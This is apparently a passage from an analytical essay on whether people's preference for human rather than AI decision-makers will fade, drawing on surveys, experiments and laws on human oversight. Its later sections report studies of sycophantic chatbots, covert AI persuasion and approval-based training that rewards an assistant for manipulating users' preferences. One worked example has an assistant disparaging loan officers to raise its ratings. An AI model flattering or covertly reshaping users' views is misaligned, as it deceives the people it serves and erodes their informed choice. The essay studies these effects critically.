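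Differences between three-year-olds and seven-year-olds in the same year are almost certainly age effects, because children that young develop quickly and the two groups grew up with much the same technology. These differences therefore cannot show what today's children will want as adults. Believing a robot about the name of an object is also different from wanting it to mark an exam or decide who gets into a school. The experiments do suggest that children who grow up with accurate machines will believe that machines are accurate. That belief would raise *b*, the advantage they see in the machine, but would not necessarily lower *c*, what they would give up to have a human decide.

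### What replacement would have done to concern about AI

Pew Research Center has asked American adults every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The table gives the share who were more concerned than excited, as reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
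|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% |
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 52% |

In 2021, younger adults were less concerned than older ones, so if people keep the views of their youth, concern should have fallen slightly as generations replaced each other. A plausible assumption is that newcomers replace 8% of adults every five years, since most adults are between 18 and 80 and five years is 8% of that span. If the newcomers resembled the under-30s of 2021, those who died resembled the over-65s, and nobody else changed their mind, the total would have changed by 0.08 × (31 − 43), or about −1 point.

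Instead it rose by 15 points, partly because the newcomers were probably not like the young of 2021. If 55% of them were more concerned than excited, like under-30s as a whole in 2026, replacement would have added 0.08 × (55 − 43), or about 1 point. The other 14 would have come from people who were adults in both years. Even if every newcomer had been more concerned than excited, replacement could have added only about 4.6 points, so at least ten of the 15 must have come from people changing their minds.

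Young adults changed their minds too. The under-30s in 2026 spanned twelve birth years, and people born in seven of those years were already adults in 2021. If the share of them who were more concerned than excited had stayed at 31%, about 89% of those who became adults later would have had to feel that way to bring the figure for all under-30s to 55%.

The timing also points to a period effect. Concern rose by at least 13 points in every age group between 2022 and 2023, far too fast for generational replacement to explain. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the obvious explanation, though Pew's figures cannot prove it. After 2023, concern kept rising among under-30s but fell among people aged 50 to 64. Young people may be reacting to something that affects them more, such as a difficult job market, in which case their concern could fade when conditions improve. Or they may stay concerned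 as they age. Three years of figures are too few to tell which.

By 2026 the gap between the oldest and youngest groups had shrunk from 12 points to 4. The same calculation now predicts that replacement will lower concern by only about 0.3 points over the next five years.

Concern about AI is different from a preference for human control. A young accountant may worry that AI will take her job and still be happy for a program to decide on her mortgage, and someone excited about AI may want a human judge. Much of the worry is about work. Among adults under 30, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But the arithmetic of generational replacement also applies to the preference for human control. If the shares of young and old people who wanted a human to decide differed by 12 points, replacement would move the overall share by about one point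 in five years.

### Young people who use AI and distrust it

Americans under 30 are more likely than older adults to use chatbots, but they are also the most pessimistic about AI. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026, 66% of under-30s used chatbots, compared with 23% of people aged 65 and over, and 27% had used them for medical advice, compared with 11%. Yet 48% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 35% of the oldest group. Older people were more often unsure, which accounts for some of the difference.

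Similarly, in Gallup's survey of 14- to 29-year-olds, about half used AI at least weekly, the same as a year earlier, but the share who felt excited about it fell from 36% to 22%. As with robotaxis, people who used AI every day were much more positive than people who never did. But excitement also fell among daily users, from 62% to 44%. About as many people used AI daily in both years, so a change in who the daily users were is less likely to explain the drop.

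Among those with jobs, 69% told Gallup they would trust work more if a person had done it without AI, 28% if a person had done it with AI, and about 3% if AI had done it alone. This question is more relevant to human control than most, but it measures beliefs about the quality of the work.

Beliefs about how well AI performs and general opinion of it can also move in opposite directions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people at driving fell by seven points, and the share who thought it was worse at giving medical advice fell by five. Over the same years, the share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% to 47%. If under-30s shared the improving view of AI's abilities, they came to see it as both more capable and more harmful.

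*Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports that 71% of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, polled in the summer of 2026, were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. This may not conflict with the previous point, because the 71% includes people who were uncomfortable the year before and still are. In the same poll, 27% believed that an employer had replaced them or someone they knew with AI, more than research on actual job losses suggests.

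At work, rank may matter more than age. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Charter of 5,002 American desk workers who used AI in their jobs. About a third of managers and executives trusted AI over their own judgement on work decisions, compared with 16.3% of other employees. Charter's Brian Elliott suggests that AI is good at the summaries leaders need, while other workers deal with details, where its mistakes show. If he is right, some young sceptics will trust AI more once they are promoted, and their distrust is partly an age effect rather than a lasting trait of their generation.

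Young people's use of AI varies widely between countries. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Almost 40% of young Brazilians used AI daily, compared with only 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Nearly half of young people in those three countries were light users, who had used it no more than a few times in the past month. Asking AI for advice also does not in itself amount to delegating decisions to it.

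Opinion also differs between countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, though worry was high in Western ones. American surveys are therefore a poor guide to what a generation growing up in Brazil will want.

### How fast replacement works

AI use is spreading much faster than generations replace one another. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of American adults who used chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although Pew worded the question slightly differently in the two years. Among people aged 65 and over, the share rose from 12% to 23%, so the growth did not depend on younger people replacing them. Children are taking up AI quickly too. Chatterjee (2026), in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, reports that nearly half of American 9- to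 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, and nearly three-quarters of children have used a chatbot by the age of 13.

At 8% every five years, replacing half of all adults takes about 31 years. Suppose that 70% of adults who die want a human to decide on loans, but only 40% of those who come of age do. Even with that large a gap, the share of all adults who want this would fall by only 2.4 percentage points in five years and about 5 in ten.

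A rapid change in what people want must therefore have some other cause. Most of New York's lift operator jobs disappeared between 1950 and 1963. Replacement at this rate would have changed only about a fifth of the adult population in that time, so if passengers stopped wanting operators during those years, most of them must have changed their minds. Europeans' opinion of robots also fell too fast between 2012 and 2017 for replacement to explain most of the decline.

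If people keep the preferences of their youth, demand for human decision-makers could last for decades. People who turned 18 before ChatGPT's release would still be about half of all adults in the mid-2050s. But banks, hospitals and courts will probably decide which human roles to keep long before then. If banks close their loan desks in the 2030s, the preference for a loan officer may fade only after those jobs are gone, as may have happened with lift operators.

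## Reasons for wanting a human that familiarity may not remove

Demand for human decision-makers is most likely to last where people want something that even a better machine would not give them. For example, a borrower who asks for a loan officer only because she doubts the scoring program has no reason to ask once her doubts are gone, but one who wants someone to answer for the decision may keep asking even if she knows the program makes fewer mistakes.

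A better machine might satisfy some of these wishes, and people might give up other wishes as they get used to machines. Borrowers who live with scoring programs could lose interest in accountability even though the experience gives them no argument against it.

### Someone who can answer for the decision

If a judge wrongly sends a man to prison, he can blame the judge, who may feel guilty, apologise or lose her job. Nobody can make a program feel guilty, although the company that sold it might have to pay compensation. Greater accuracy would make such errors rarer, but it should do little to weaken this reason for wanting a human, because the victims of the remaining errors would still have nobody to blame.

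In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported nine studies of decisions about driving, parole, medicine and war. In the first, about 240 Americans and Canadians read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half were told that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and half were told that a computer program would. On a five-point scale of acceptability, the human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80, a gap of 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

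In later studies, participants still objected when they read that the machine's decision had turned out well, so their resistance did not come only from expecting worse results. They objected partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. Bigman and Gray reduced the resistance by limiting the machine to advising a human, but not by making it seem more capable of feeling. Presenting the machine as more expert helped only when they made its advantage especially obvious, which suggests that even moral objections depended partly on performance.

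People raise the same kind of objection to autonomous weapons. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports that people strongly disapprove of these weapons, largely because they see them as less moral, even though the weapons could be more efficient than soldiers. The review distinguishes trust in how well a system works from trust in its morals. People might trust a more accurate weapon to work well without trusting its morals.

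However, people who face a moral decision can be more willing to hand it to a machine than to another person. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, asked participants to choose between a $5 donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation that would give seven children vitamin A. Participants could also delegate the choice, some to an AI and the others to a person. In representative samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to the person. The gap was about 14 percentage points when the experimenter paid out some of the donations and 5 points when the choice was hypothetical.

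Most people kept the decision, and those who delegated it felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI. A machine that nobody can blame appeals to people who would otherwise take the blame, but not to those who would suffer from its mistakes. Hüholt cites an experiment about a fictional layoff in which the people affected favoured a human decision-maker. So officials could become keener to delegate as they get used to AI, while the public wants an accountable human as much as before.

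Escaping blame may not be the main reason people delegate to AI, though. In an earlier experiment with 800 participants, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a human. The percentages imply that 13 of the 68 people who chose the AI wanted to hand over responsibility, as did 12 of the 27 who chose the human. But 30 of those who chose the AI expected it to decide better, compared with one of those who chose the human. Most of the extra delegation to AI therefore came from people who expected better decisions. Hüholt suggests that people may adopt this belief to justify delegating, since they can't easily check how good an AI is at moral decisions.

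### Being treated as an individual

Patients may prefer a doctor because they expect a program to treat them as average cases. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) called this concern *uniqueness neglect* in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. In their experiments, people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. People also responded less to differences in providers' performance when the choice involved an AI, so evidence that a medical program is better may persuade patients less than it should.

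People who considered themselves more unusual resisted medical AI more strongly. But Longoni and colleagues found that the concern about AI overlooking what is unusual about a patient disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the care was for someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. A patient with this concern is mostly worried about what the machine can do. If a program correctly takes account of her rare allergy, she has evidence against the worry, and years of such experience might remove it.

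Critics reanalysed the data and found that people clearly preferred the AI when they knew it outperformed the human. The researchers replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020) that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. They argued that people weigh their resistance against other things, such as cost and performance. In the loan example's terms, *c*, the amount a patient would give up to have a human decide, is above zero but finite, so a large enough machine advantage *b* outweighs it.

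How much this concern matters may also depend on the country. In a comparison that Everett and colleagues describe, Americans who worried about uniqueness neglect trusted AI less, while among Indians, acceptance was linked to familiarity with the algorithm.

Some people want individual treatment as a form of respect, not because it leads to better decisions. A defendant may want a judge to consider his own life even if a formula predicts reoffending more accurately. Even with more facts about him, the formula would still base its prediction on what similar people had done, so greater accuracy would not answer his objection. The medical experiments provide little evidence of how common this objection is, because patients mainly want the right treatment.

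### Being heard by a person

A borrower who explains why she missed a payment may want another person to understand what happened. A program could record her explanation and weigh it correctly without satisfying that wish. She may also care whether the listener can change the decision, as the officer who makes it can and a sympathetic receptionist cannot.

The closest evidence comes from the survey by Wheeler and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents' average preference for automation was 2.40 for travel but only 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. They wanted AI to do none of the task in 32% of the mental health scenarios, twice the share across all scenarios. They also trusted AI least in this area and had some of their strongest privacy concerns there. Their resistance may therefore have come from doubts about AI's abilities or worries about privacy, both of which could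 fade with good experience.

Familiarity may weaken the wish to be heard by a human more than the wish for accountability, because software can seem to listen and people can get used to a new chatbot within weeks. In Hüholt's experiments on chatbot design, people wanted more warmth and empathy from a chatbot for tasks they associated with humans, and ChatGPT did not supply enough. A warmer chatbot might satisfy some of them, but probably not a mother who wants a human to hear her case before a court takes her children away.

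### The meaning of a human act

People sometimes care who did something even when the result is the same. *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, by Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, reports a study in which 144 students imagined either getting a tattoo or having one removed. They could choose a human or a robot supervised by a human, and were told that the results would be identical. On a six-point scale, where 3.5 is neutral and higher numbers mean a stronger preference for the human, the average was 5.03 for getting a tattoo and 4.03 for removing one.

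A second experiment removed the human touch by using printed posters. Participants imagined being doctors choosing a poster of a skull for their office, and either a human or an algorithm had designed each poster. Saying that a human had designed a particular poster raised its rating by about 2.1 points on a seven-point scale if the poster was for decoration, but by only 1.1 if it was for teaching patients anatomy. Participants seemed to care more about human work when the object would express something about them.

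A third experiment helps explain why. People wanted humans to make their spectacle frames but did not mind whether humans or robots made the lenses. The difference was 0.78 points on a six-point scale, and Granulo and colleagues attribute 0.22 of it to people wanting frames to be more distinctive. Robots that made every frame different could satisfy that part of the preference. But as machine-made goods become more common, human work becomes rarer and may seem more distinctive, so familiarity with machines could strengthen the preference for it.

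These experiments are about who makes things, and only some decisions have a comparable meaning. A program could correctly identify which prisoners deserve a pardon, but many people would not regard its output as forgiveness. The same is probably true of an apology or a personal recommendation. When a bank sets an overdraft limit, most customers only want the right number. Symbolic reasons are therefore likely to preserve a few human roles for a long time but have little effect on the rest.

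### Keeping the decision for oneself

People may also want to make a decision themselves, whether a human or an algorithm would otherwise make it. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) tested how much this matters with three experiments of about 210 people each. (The abstract gives a total of 841, but the three samples add up to 631.) Participants compared an algorithm with a human expert. Each would either make the decision outright or leave the participant the final say, and each offered either a good or a poor result. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

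In an imaginary investment, participants rated the algorithm 2.4 points higher when its expected return was 21% rather than 3%, and 0.5 points higher when they had the final say. If ratings rise evenly with returns, having the final say raised ratings as much as about 4 extra percentage points of return would. When participants had a real £1 to invest, the final say made no detectable difference.

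For dating, by contrast, raising the accuracy of an algorithm's matches from 75% to 95% increased its rating by 1.3 points, while leaving participants the final say increased it by 1.7. By the same calculation, the final say was worth about 26 percentage points of accuracy. The dating choices were also imaginary, so people might give up less accuracy for control in practice. Still, the contrast suggests that people value control more when a decision is personal and has no obvious way to be scored.

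Participants in the dating experiment also cared more about keeping the final say than about avoiding machines. The average rating was 5.6 when only the algorithm offered the final say and 2.2 when only the human did. When both offered the same amount of control, Schaap and colleagues found a slight preference for the human. A machine that advises but leaves the decision to the user can therefore satisfy people who want the final say. Better advice doesn't remove the wish to decide, although people may lose more by overriding it.

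Wheeler and colleagues found a similar arrangement when respondents described how they wanted AI to do a task. One respondent wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". But only 8.8% of the answers that the researchers could classify included an explicit request for approval or other control. Two-thirds were requests for help or collaboration, which usually leaves the person in charge, though that may not be why they wanted it. The question also went only to people who wanted AI to do at least some of the task, so the answers exclude those who objected most.

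People can also enjoy making decisions. In the same survey, people who worried more that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it. But a one-point increase in trust in the AI went with about six times as large a change in automation preference as a one-point increase in this worry did. In everyday tasks, beliefs about the AI seem to matter much more than this worry, though these are correlations and respondents never used the agents they rated.

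### Telling beliefs from tastes

A person who names a moral or personal reason may still be thinking about performance. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, describes a way to separate the two. In Antoniou's model, someone judges a piece of work partly by what she can see of its quality and partly by what she already believes about whoever produced it. Her bias in favour of humans is

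*w* × (*h* − *a*) + *d*

where *h* and *a* are how good she thinks humans and algorithms are on average, and *d* is how much more she dislikes getting the work from an algorithm. The weight *w* is the precision of her prior belief divided by the combined precision of that belief and the evidence in front of her. If the two are equally precise, *w* is a half. If the evidence is nine times as precise, *w* is a tenth.

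Suppose she rates humans at 70 and algorithms at 60, and *d* is 4. With equally precise evidence, her bias is 9 points. With evidence nine times as precise, it is 5, and if she sees the quality perfectly, it is 4. Better evidence removes the part of the bias that comes from beliefs and leaves the part that comes from taste, which *c* measures in the loan example.

Antoniou tested the model in March 2025 with 349 people in Britain. They judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and earned 50p for each one they judged correctly. Some were told that the answers came from economists, some that the same answers came from AI chatbots, and some were told nothing about the source. About half the participants saw questions with clear mathematical answers, and the others saw questions that required more judgement. If beliefs caused aversion, it should have been stronger for the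 questions that required more judgement.

Participants showed no significant bias towards humans on either kind of question, so there was no measured aversion to divide into beliefs and tastes. For the mathematical questions, Antoniou's test ruled out only a fairly large effect, equivalent to a 15-point difference in the share of answers that people accepted. Participants also earned money by judging accurately, so even someone who disliked AI had a reason to accept its correct answers. And they were checking answers to economics questions, which is very different from letting an AI decide whether they get a loan or go to prison.

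The tattoo experiment comes closer to isolating taste, because participants read that the human and the robot produced identical results. Most still preferred the human, and if they believed what they read, a difference in performance cannot explain that preference.

### Why these reasons may fade anyway

None of these experiments measured the same people's preferences years apart, so they cannot show that any of the reasons lasts. When Bigman and Gray asked about life-and-death decisions in self-driving cars, hardly anyone had ridden in a car without a driver. Researchers could repeat the question in San Francisco and in a similar city without robotaxis, and also ask people how safe they think the cars are. This would show whether people who live with robotaxis object less.

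People may also overstate their resistance. Everett and colleagues describe a study in several countries in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either.

Moral objections can also weaken quickly, as they did for IVF, though not for human cloning. Ten years of shorter waits and fewer wrongful convictions might similarly weaken objections to automated sentencing. The wish for accountability has more support than most reasons for wanting a human, because it rests not only on individual feelings but also on the need of courts and regulators to know who is responsible when something goes wrong.

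### Laws that require a human

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, turns some of these reasons into legal rights. It gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person consents or where a contract makes the automated decision necessary. In both cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side of the story and contest the decision. These protections give people a hearing and someone to hold to account, however accurate the program is.

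The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, including many used in lending and hiring, to design them so that human overseers can override their output or stop them. Hüholt observes that many legal frameworks are meant to keep sensitive moral decisions under human control.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement that covers human oversight. Burnham was talking about control over AI as a whole, which would not necessarily give a borrower the right to a loan officer.

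Rules like these can sustain a preference. If banks must offer a human decision, borrowers continue to see it as normal, as New Jersey drivers do with petrol station attendants. Loan officers keep practising, so their decisions remain worth asking for. A legal right may also persuade people, including those who had never thought about it, that they are owed a human decision.

A law that lets people request human review may only record what voters wanted when politicians passed it. If voters stop caring, politicians can repeal it or let companies ignore it. The law can even discourage people from asking for a human if the reviewer almost always agrees with the machine. Suppose requesting a review takes $40 worth of a rejected borrower's time, and the loan is worth $400 to her. If reviewers overturn one refusal in five, a review is worth $80 to her on average, which is more than the time it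 takes. If they overturn one in fifty, it is worth only $8, and she may stop asking even though she wants a genuine human decision as much as before.

Counting requests for human review therefore will not show whether a law has preserved the preference. Researchers would need to measure what people would give up for a reviewer who has the power to change the decision, and track this over time in countries with and without such a law. As with cities that get robotaxis at different times, they should compare changes in the preference, because people in countries that pass these laws may have cared more about human review from the start. Surveys from before the law would help show whether preferences in the countries were already diverging.

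## How AI systems could change what people want from human deciders

Chatbots have more ways than earlier machines to influence whether people want a human to decide. In the 1950s, a driverless lift could only play a recorded message to win over its passengers. A chatbot can argue that a program should decide on a loan, or help a borrower so patiently that the loan officer seems brusque. It can also write stories that teach her children who normally makes such decisions. Companies train chatbots partly on users' approval, which may favour systems that change what users approve of.

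No published experiment appears to have measured whether any of this makes people care less about having a human decide. Researchers have measured AI's influence on political opinions, donations, friendships, writing and speech. Applying their results to the preference for human control is an inference, and it is weaker in some cases than in others.

### Open persuasion

Suppose a bank's chatbot tries to talk the loan applicant into letting the program decide. It could argue that the program makes fewer mistakes, which would raise *b*, the advantage she sees in it, without changing her preference. Or it could argue that she has no good reason to care who decides, which would change her preference by lowering *c*, the value she places on a human decision.

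Chatbots can change opinions in a single conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics and had weeks to prepare, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat. AI moved it 4.6 points further. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

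AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the experimenters held it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. A chatbot that works this way would mostly change the applicant's beliefs about the program, perhaps making them less accurate, and might not change her wish for a human decision.

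Most of the effect also wore off. Five to ten months later, AI's influence on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues could detect no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. Participants may have forgotten the facts, or they may tend to return to their earlier opinions when the persuasion stops.

Outside experiments, people can also end a conversation with a persuasive chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion studies people who have to sit through it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever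 the topic came up. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, equivalent to 21 points.

That result fits the argument of Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, that AI's effects on politics should have shown up by now if it persuaded people as well in real life as it does in studies. Tadepalli finds no evidence of such effects. But people who use a chatbot for recipes and emails may seldom discuss economic policy with it. They probably ask far more often whether to see a doctor or get a second opinion, and each time the chatbot can favour or discourage a human decision.

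Even a weak influence could matter if it built up over years. Adding 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks would produce a very large shift of about 2.2 standard deviations after a decade. But if 30% of any shift faded every eight weeks, the total would level off at about 0.11 standard deviations, or roughly 3 percentage points. At that rate, about 14% of an effect would remain after ten months, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found. The total would be larger if covert influence fades more slowly than the effect of one conversation, which it may.

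AI may also weaken a preference more easily than it strengthens one. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less confident in their views on housing, immigration and economic policy for up to 21 days. When the researchers instructed the AI to strengthen people's views instead, they found no effect. If preferences for human control respond the same way, chatbots arguing on both sides would leave people less sure that they want a human to decide. People who would refuse a machine under any circumstances may react differently. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, suggests that people with extreme views may hold to them more stubbornly when a chatbot disagrees.

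### Agreeable help and human advisers

A chatbot could reduce demand for loan officers without mentioning them. Suppose $150 of the applicant's $300 preference for a human decision comes from wanting someone to answer for the decision, and $150 from wanting a person to listen to her. For months, she discusses her money worries every evening with a chatbot that never hurries her and usually takes her side. When she next meets a loan officer, he has twenty minutes and asks why she missed a payment. He is as attentive as before, but being heard by him is now worth only $40 to her. Her *c* has fallen to $190, which is less than the program's $200 advantage, so she lets the program decide. This could happen even if nobody had argued with her and she had never used the scoring program.

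The best evidence for this route comes from research on *sycophantic* AI systems, which affirm whatever their users think. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) first asked people what they wanted from AI and from those close to them. People looked to friends and family much more than to AI for understanding and reassurance, but there was no clear difference for practical information. Yet a sycophantic chatbot gave people more understanding and reassurance than a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides.

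The main experiment lasted three weeks and began with 1,400 Americans, 1,364 of whom were included in the analysis. One group had a sycophantic chatbot, one had a neutral chatbot, one had a chatbot that challenged them, and a fourth had none. Each person with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters, many involving doubtful plans such as refusing to help someone or going without sleep. Every week, they rated how inclined they were to seek advice from the chatbot and from close friends and family. People preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The gap in how well people felt understood by friends and family versus the chatbot was 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot and 0.13 with the sycophantic one.

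Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people. In a separate experiment, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them. The conversation had apparently changed the standard by which they judged friends and relatives.

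These effects are small, and the smaller gap in advice-seeking appeared early rather than growing over the three weeks. The main comparison was between two chatbots, so it measures the added effect of flattery, not the effect of starting to use a chatbot. The effect seems to have come largely from people feeling understood, but also from finding the conversations helpful, so beliefs about the quality of the advice may also have contributed.

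Someone who takes advice from a chatbot may still want a human to decide, and the chatbot's flattery might even help preserve that preference. If she says that a human should decide, a sycophantic chatbot will probably agree, even while its patience makes human deciders seem cold by comparison.

Researchers could adapt this experiment by measuring participants' control premium at the start and end of the three weeks. By the rule of thumb used for the habituation experiment, they would need about 440 people in each group to detect an effect as large as the one on advice-seeking, about 0.19 standard deviations. To detect an effect as small as 0.034 standard deviations, they would need about 14,000 in each group, so they could easily miss a slow drift.

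### Training that rewards approval

AI companies train chatbots partly on which answers people like. The usual methods assume that a user's preferences stay fixed while the system learns to satisfy them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues (2024) present a mathematical framework in which an AI's actions can change what a person wants, and the new preferences then determine how well the AI scores. They show that training a system as if preferences were fixed can reward it for influencing users in ways they may not want.

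Suppose an assistant can either refer a user to a loan officer or handle her application itself, and she rates it out of ten each time. She prefers a human to decide, so she gives it 8 for a referral and 6 for handling the application. Over ten applications, an assistant that always refers her gets 80 points. A second assistant handles every application itself and keeps remarking on how slow loan officers are. It gets 6 for each of the first two applications, but by then her preference has changed, and it gets 9 for each of the other eight. Its total is 84, though it would have been 60 by her original standards. Training for the highest total favours the second assistant, even if nobody at the company wanted to change her preference.

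Scoring the assistant by the user's original preferences would remove this incentive, but it would also penalise an assistant for helping her reach a new view she was glad to have. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when preferences can change, and conclude that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious.

The strength of the incentive depends on what a company measures. Training or selecting models by how long people keep using them directly rewards changes in taste that show up in later conversations, while training only on ratings of single replies does not.

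Experiments since 2024 support one part of this argument, that users reward things they would object to. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They liked it because they felt understood, and they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

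Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found a similar conflict in political writing. They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs giving their opinions and then edit AI versions until the text reflected their views. Writers preferred the AI version in 63% of cases. But readers who did not know which versions were AI-assisted thought those versions came from people with more extreme opinions, and most writers said they did not want to seem more extreme. Warning another group of writers about such distortions did not significantly change how often they preferred the AI version.

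Röttger and colleagues then trained a scoring model to pick AI paragraphs that stayed closer to the writer's real position. This reduced the distortion, but writers accepted the results less often. A company that maximised acceptance would therefore have kept the distortion. This is evidence of a bad incentive, though the AI here misrepresented people's opinions rather than changing them. Nobody appears to have shown that a commercial chatbot has learned to weaken its users' preference for human deciders.

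### Machine-written stories, news and norms

People also learn what to want from stories, news and one another. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to select and personalise more and more of the culture people see, and eventually to produce most of it. Human creators might survive in niche markets or as directors of AI-driven work, and some might begin to write for AI audiences, much as people now make videos to suit recommendation algorithms. Harmful ideas and habits might spread faster if nothing limited them.

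AI-written stories could weaken people's preference for human control. AI might make stories so cheaply that it comes to write most of them. Programs would routinely mark exams and settle disputes in these stories, because the world increasingly works that way. Children who grow up with the stories would see nothing odd in this, so fewer people would ask for a human, and later stories would contain even fewer human deciders. The opposite could also happen, because AI models learned to write from a human culture full of stories about machines that turn on their makers, and may keep that fear alive.

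*Memetic Capture* (2026) makes the stronger claim that human disempowerment begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it points to the political effects of social media algorithms, citing a work from 2014. Those algorithms selected from what people had written, so their effects are an imperfect guide to what happens when AI systems do the writing.

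*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects estimates of how much text language models already write or help write. Researchers used a language model to help write at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical papers. By September 2024, language models had produced or modified an estimated 22% of the text in computer science papers, but only 9% in mathematics papers.

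AI has also changed how people speak. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, tracked words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve". They estimated how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, using a comparison series meant to follow the word's earlier trend. After ChatGPT's release, "delve" became more common than they had estimated, both in about 740,000 hours of podcasts and in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube.

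Some of those speakers may have been reading out scripts that ChatGPT wrote. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) therefore looked at 22 million words of unscripted conversation from podcasts, and found the same kind of change. The models probably use these words so often because they were trained on human ratings. If so, a quirk of that training has spread into ordinary speech without anyone intending it. But people can pick up a word without effort and without committing themselves to anything, so this doesn't show that they would absorb a view about judges or doctors as easily.

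AI writing assistants may affect people's opinions. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that the doctoral student Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. They were twice as likely as people writing alone to produce a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

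In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen without people noticing. They analysed 1,291 writing sessions on the same question and interviewed 19 other people while replaying their sessions to them. A suggestion appeared whenever the writer paused, often before she had worked out what she thought. She then asked herself whether she agreed with it rather than what she wanted to say, and if she agreed, she added examples from her own life. About 31% of the average AI-assisted essay came directly from the AI, and the topics followed its bias. Even people who rejected a suggestion often went on to argue against it. Writers still felt in control, and one denied any influence "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions".

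Writers could reject any suggestion but had no control over which ones appeared. Suppose the loan applicant uses an assistant to write to her bank after a refusal. If it suggests asking for a faster decision or a smaller loan, she may consider each idea and never think of asking for a person to decide. She might still want that as much as before, but her wish would not have affected what she did.

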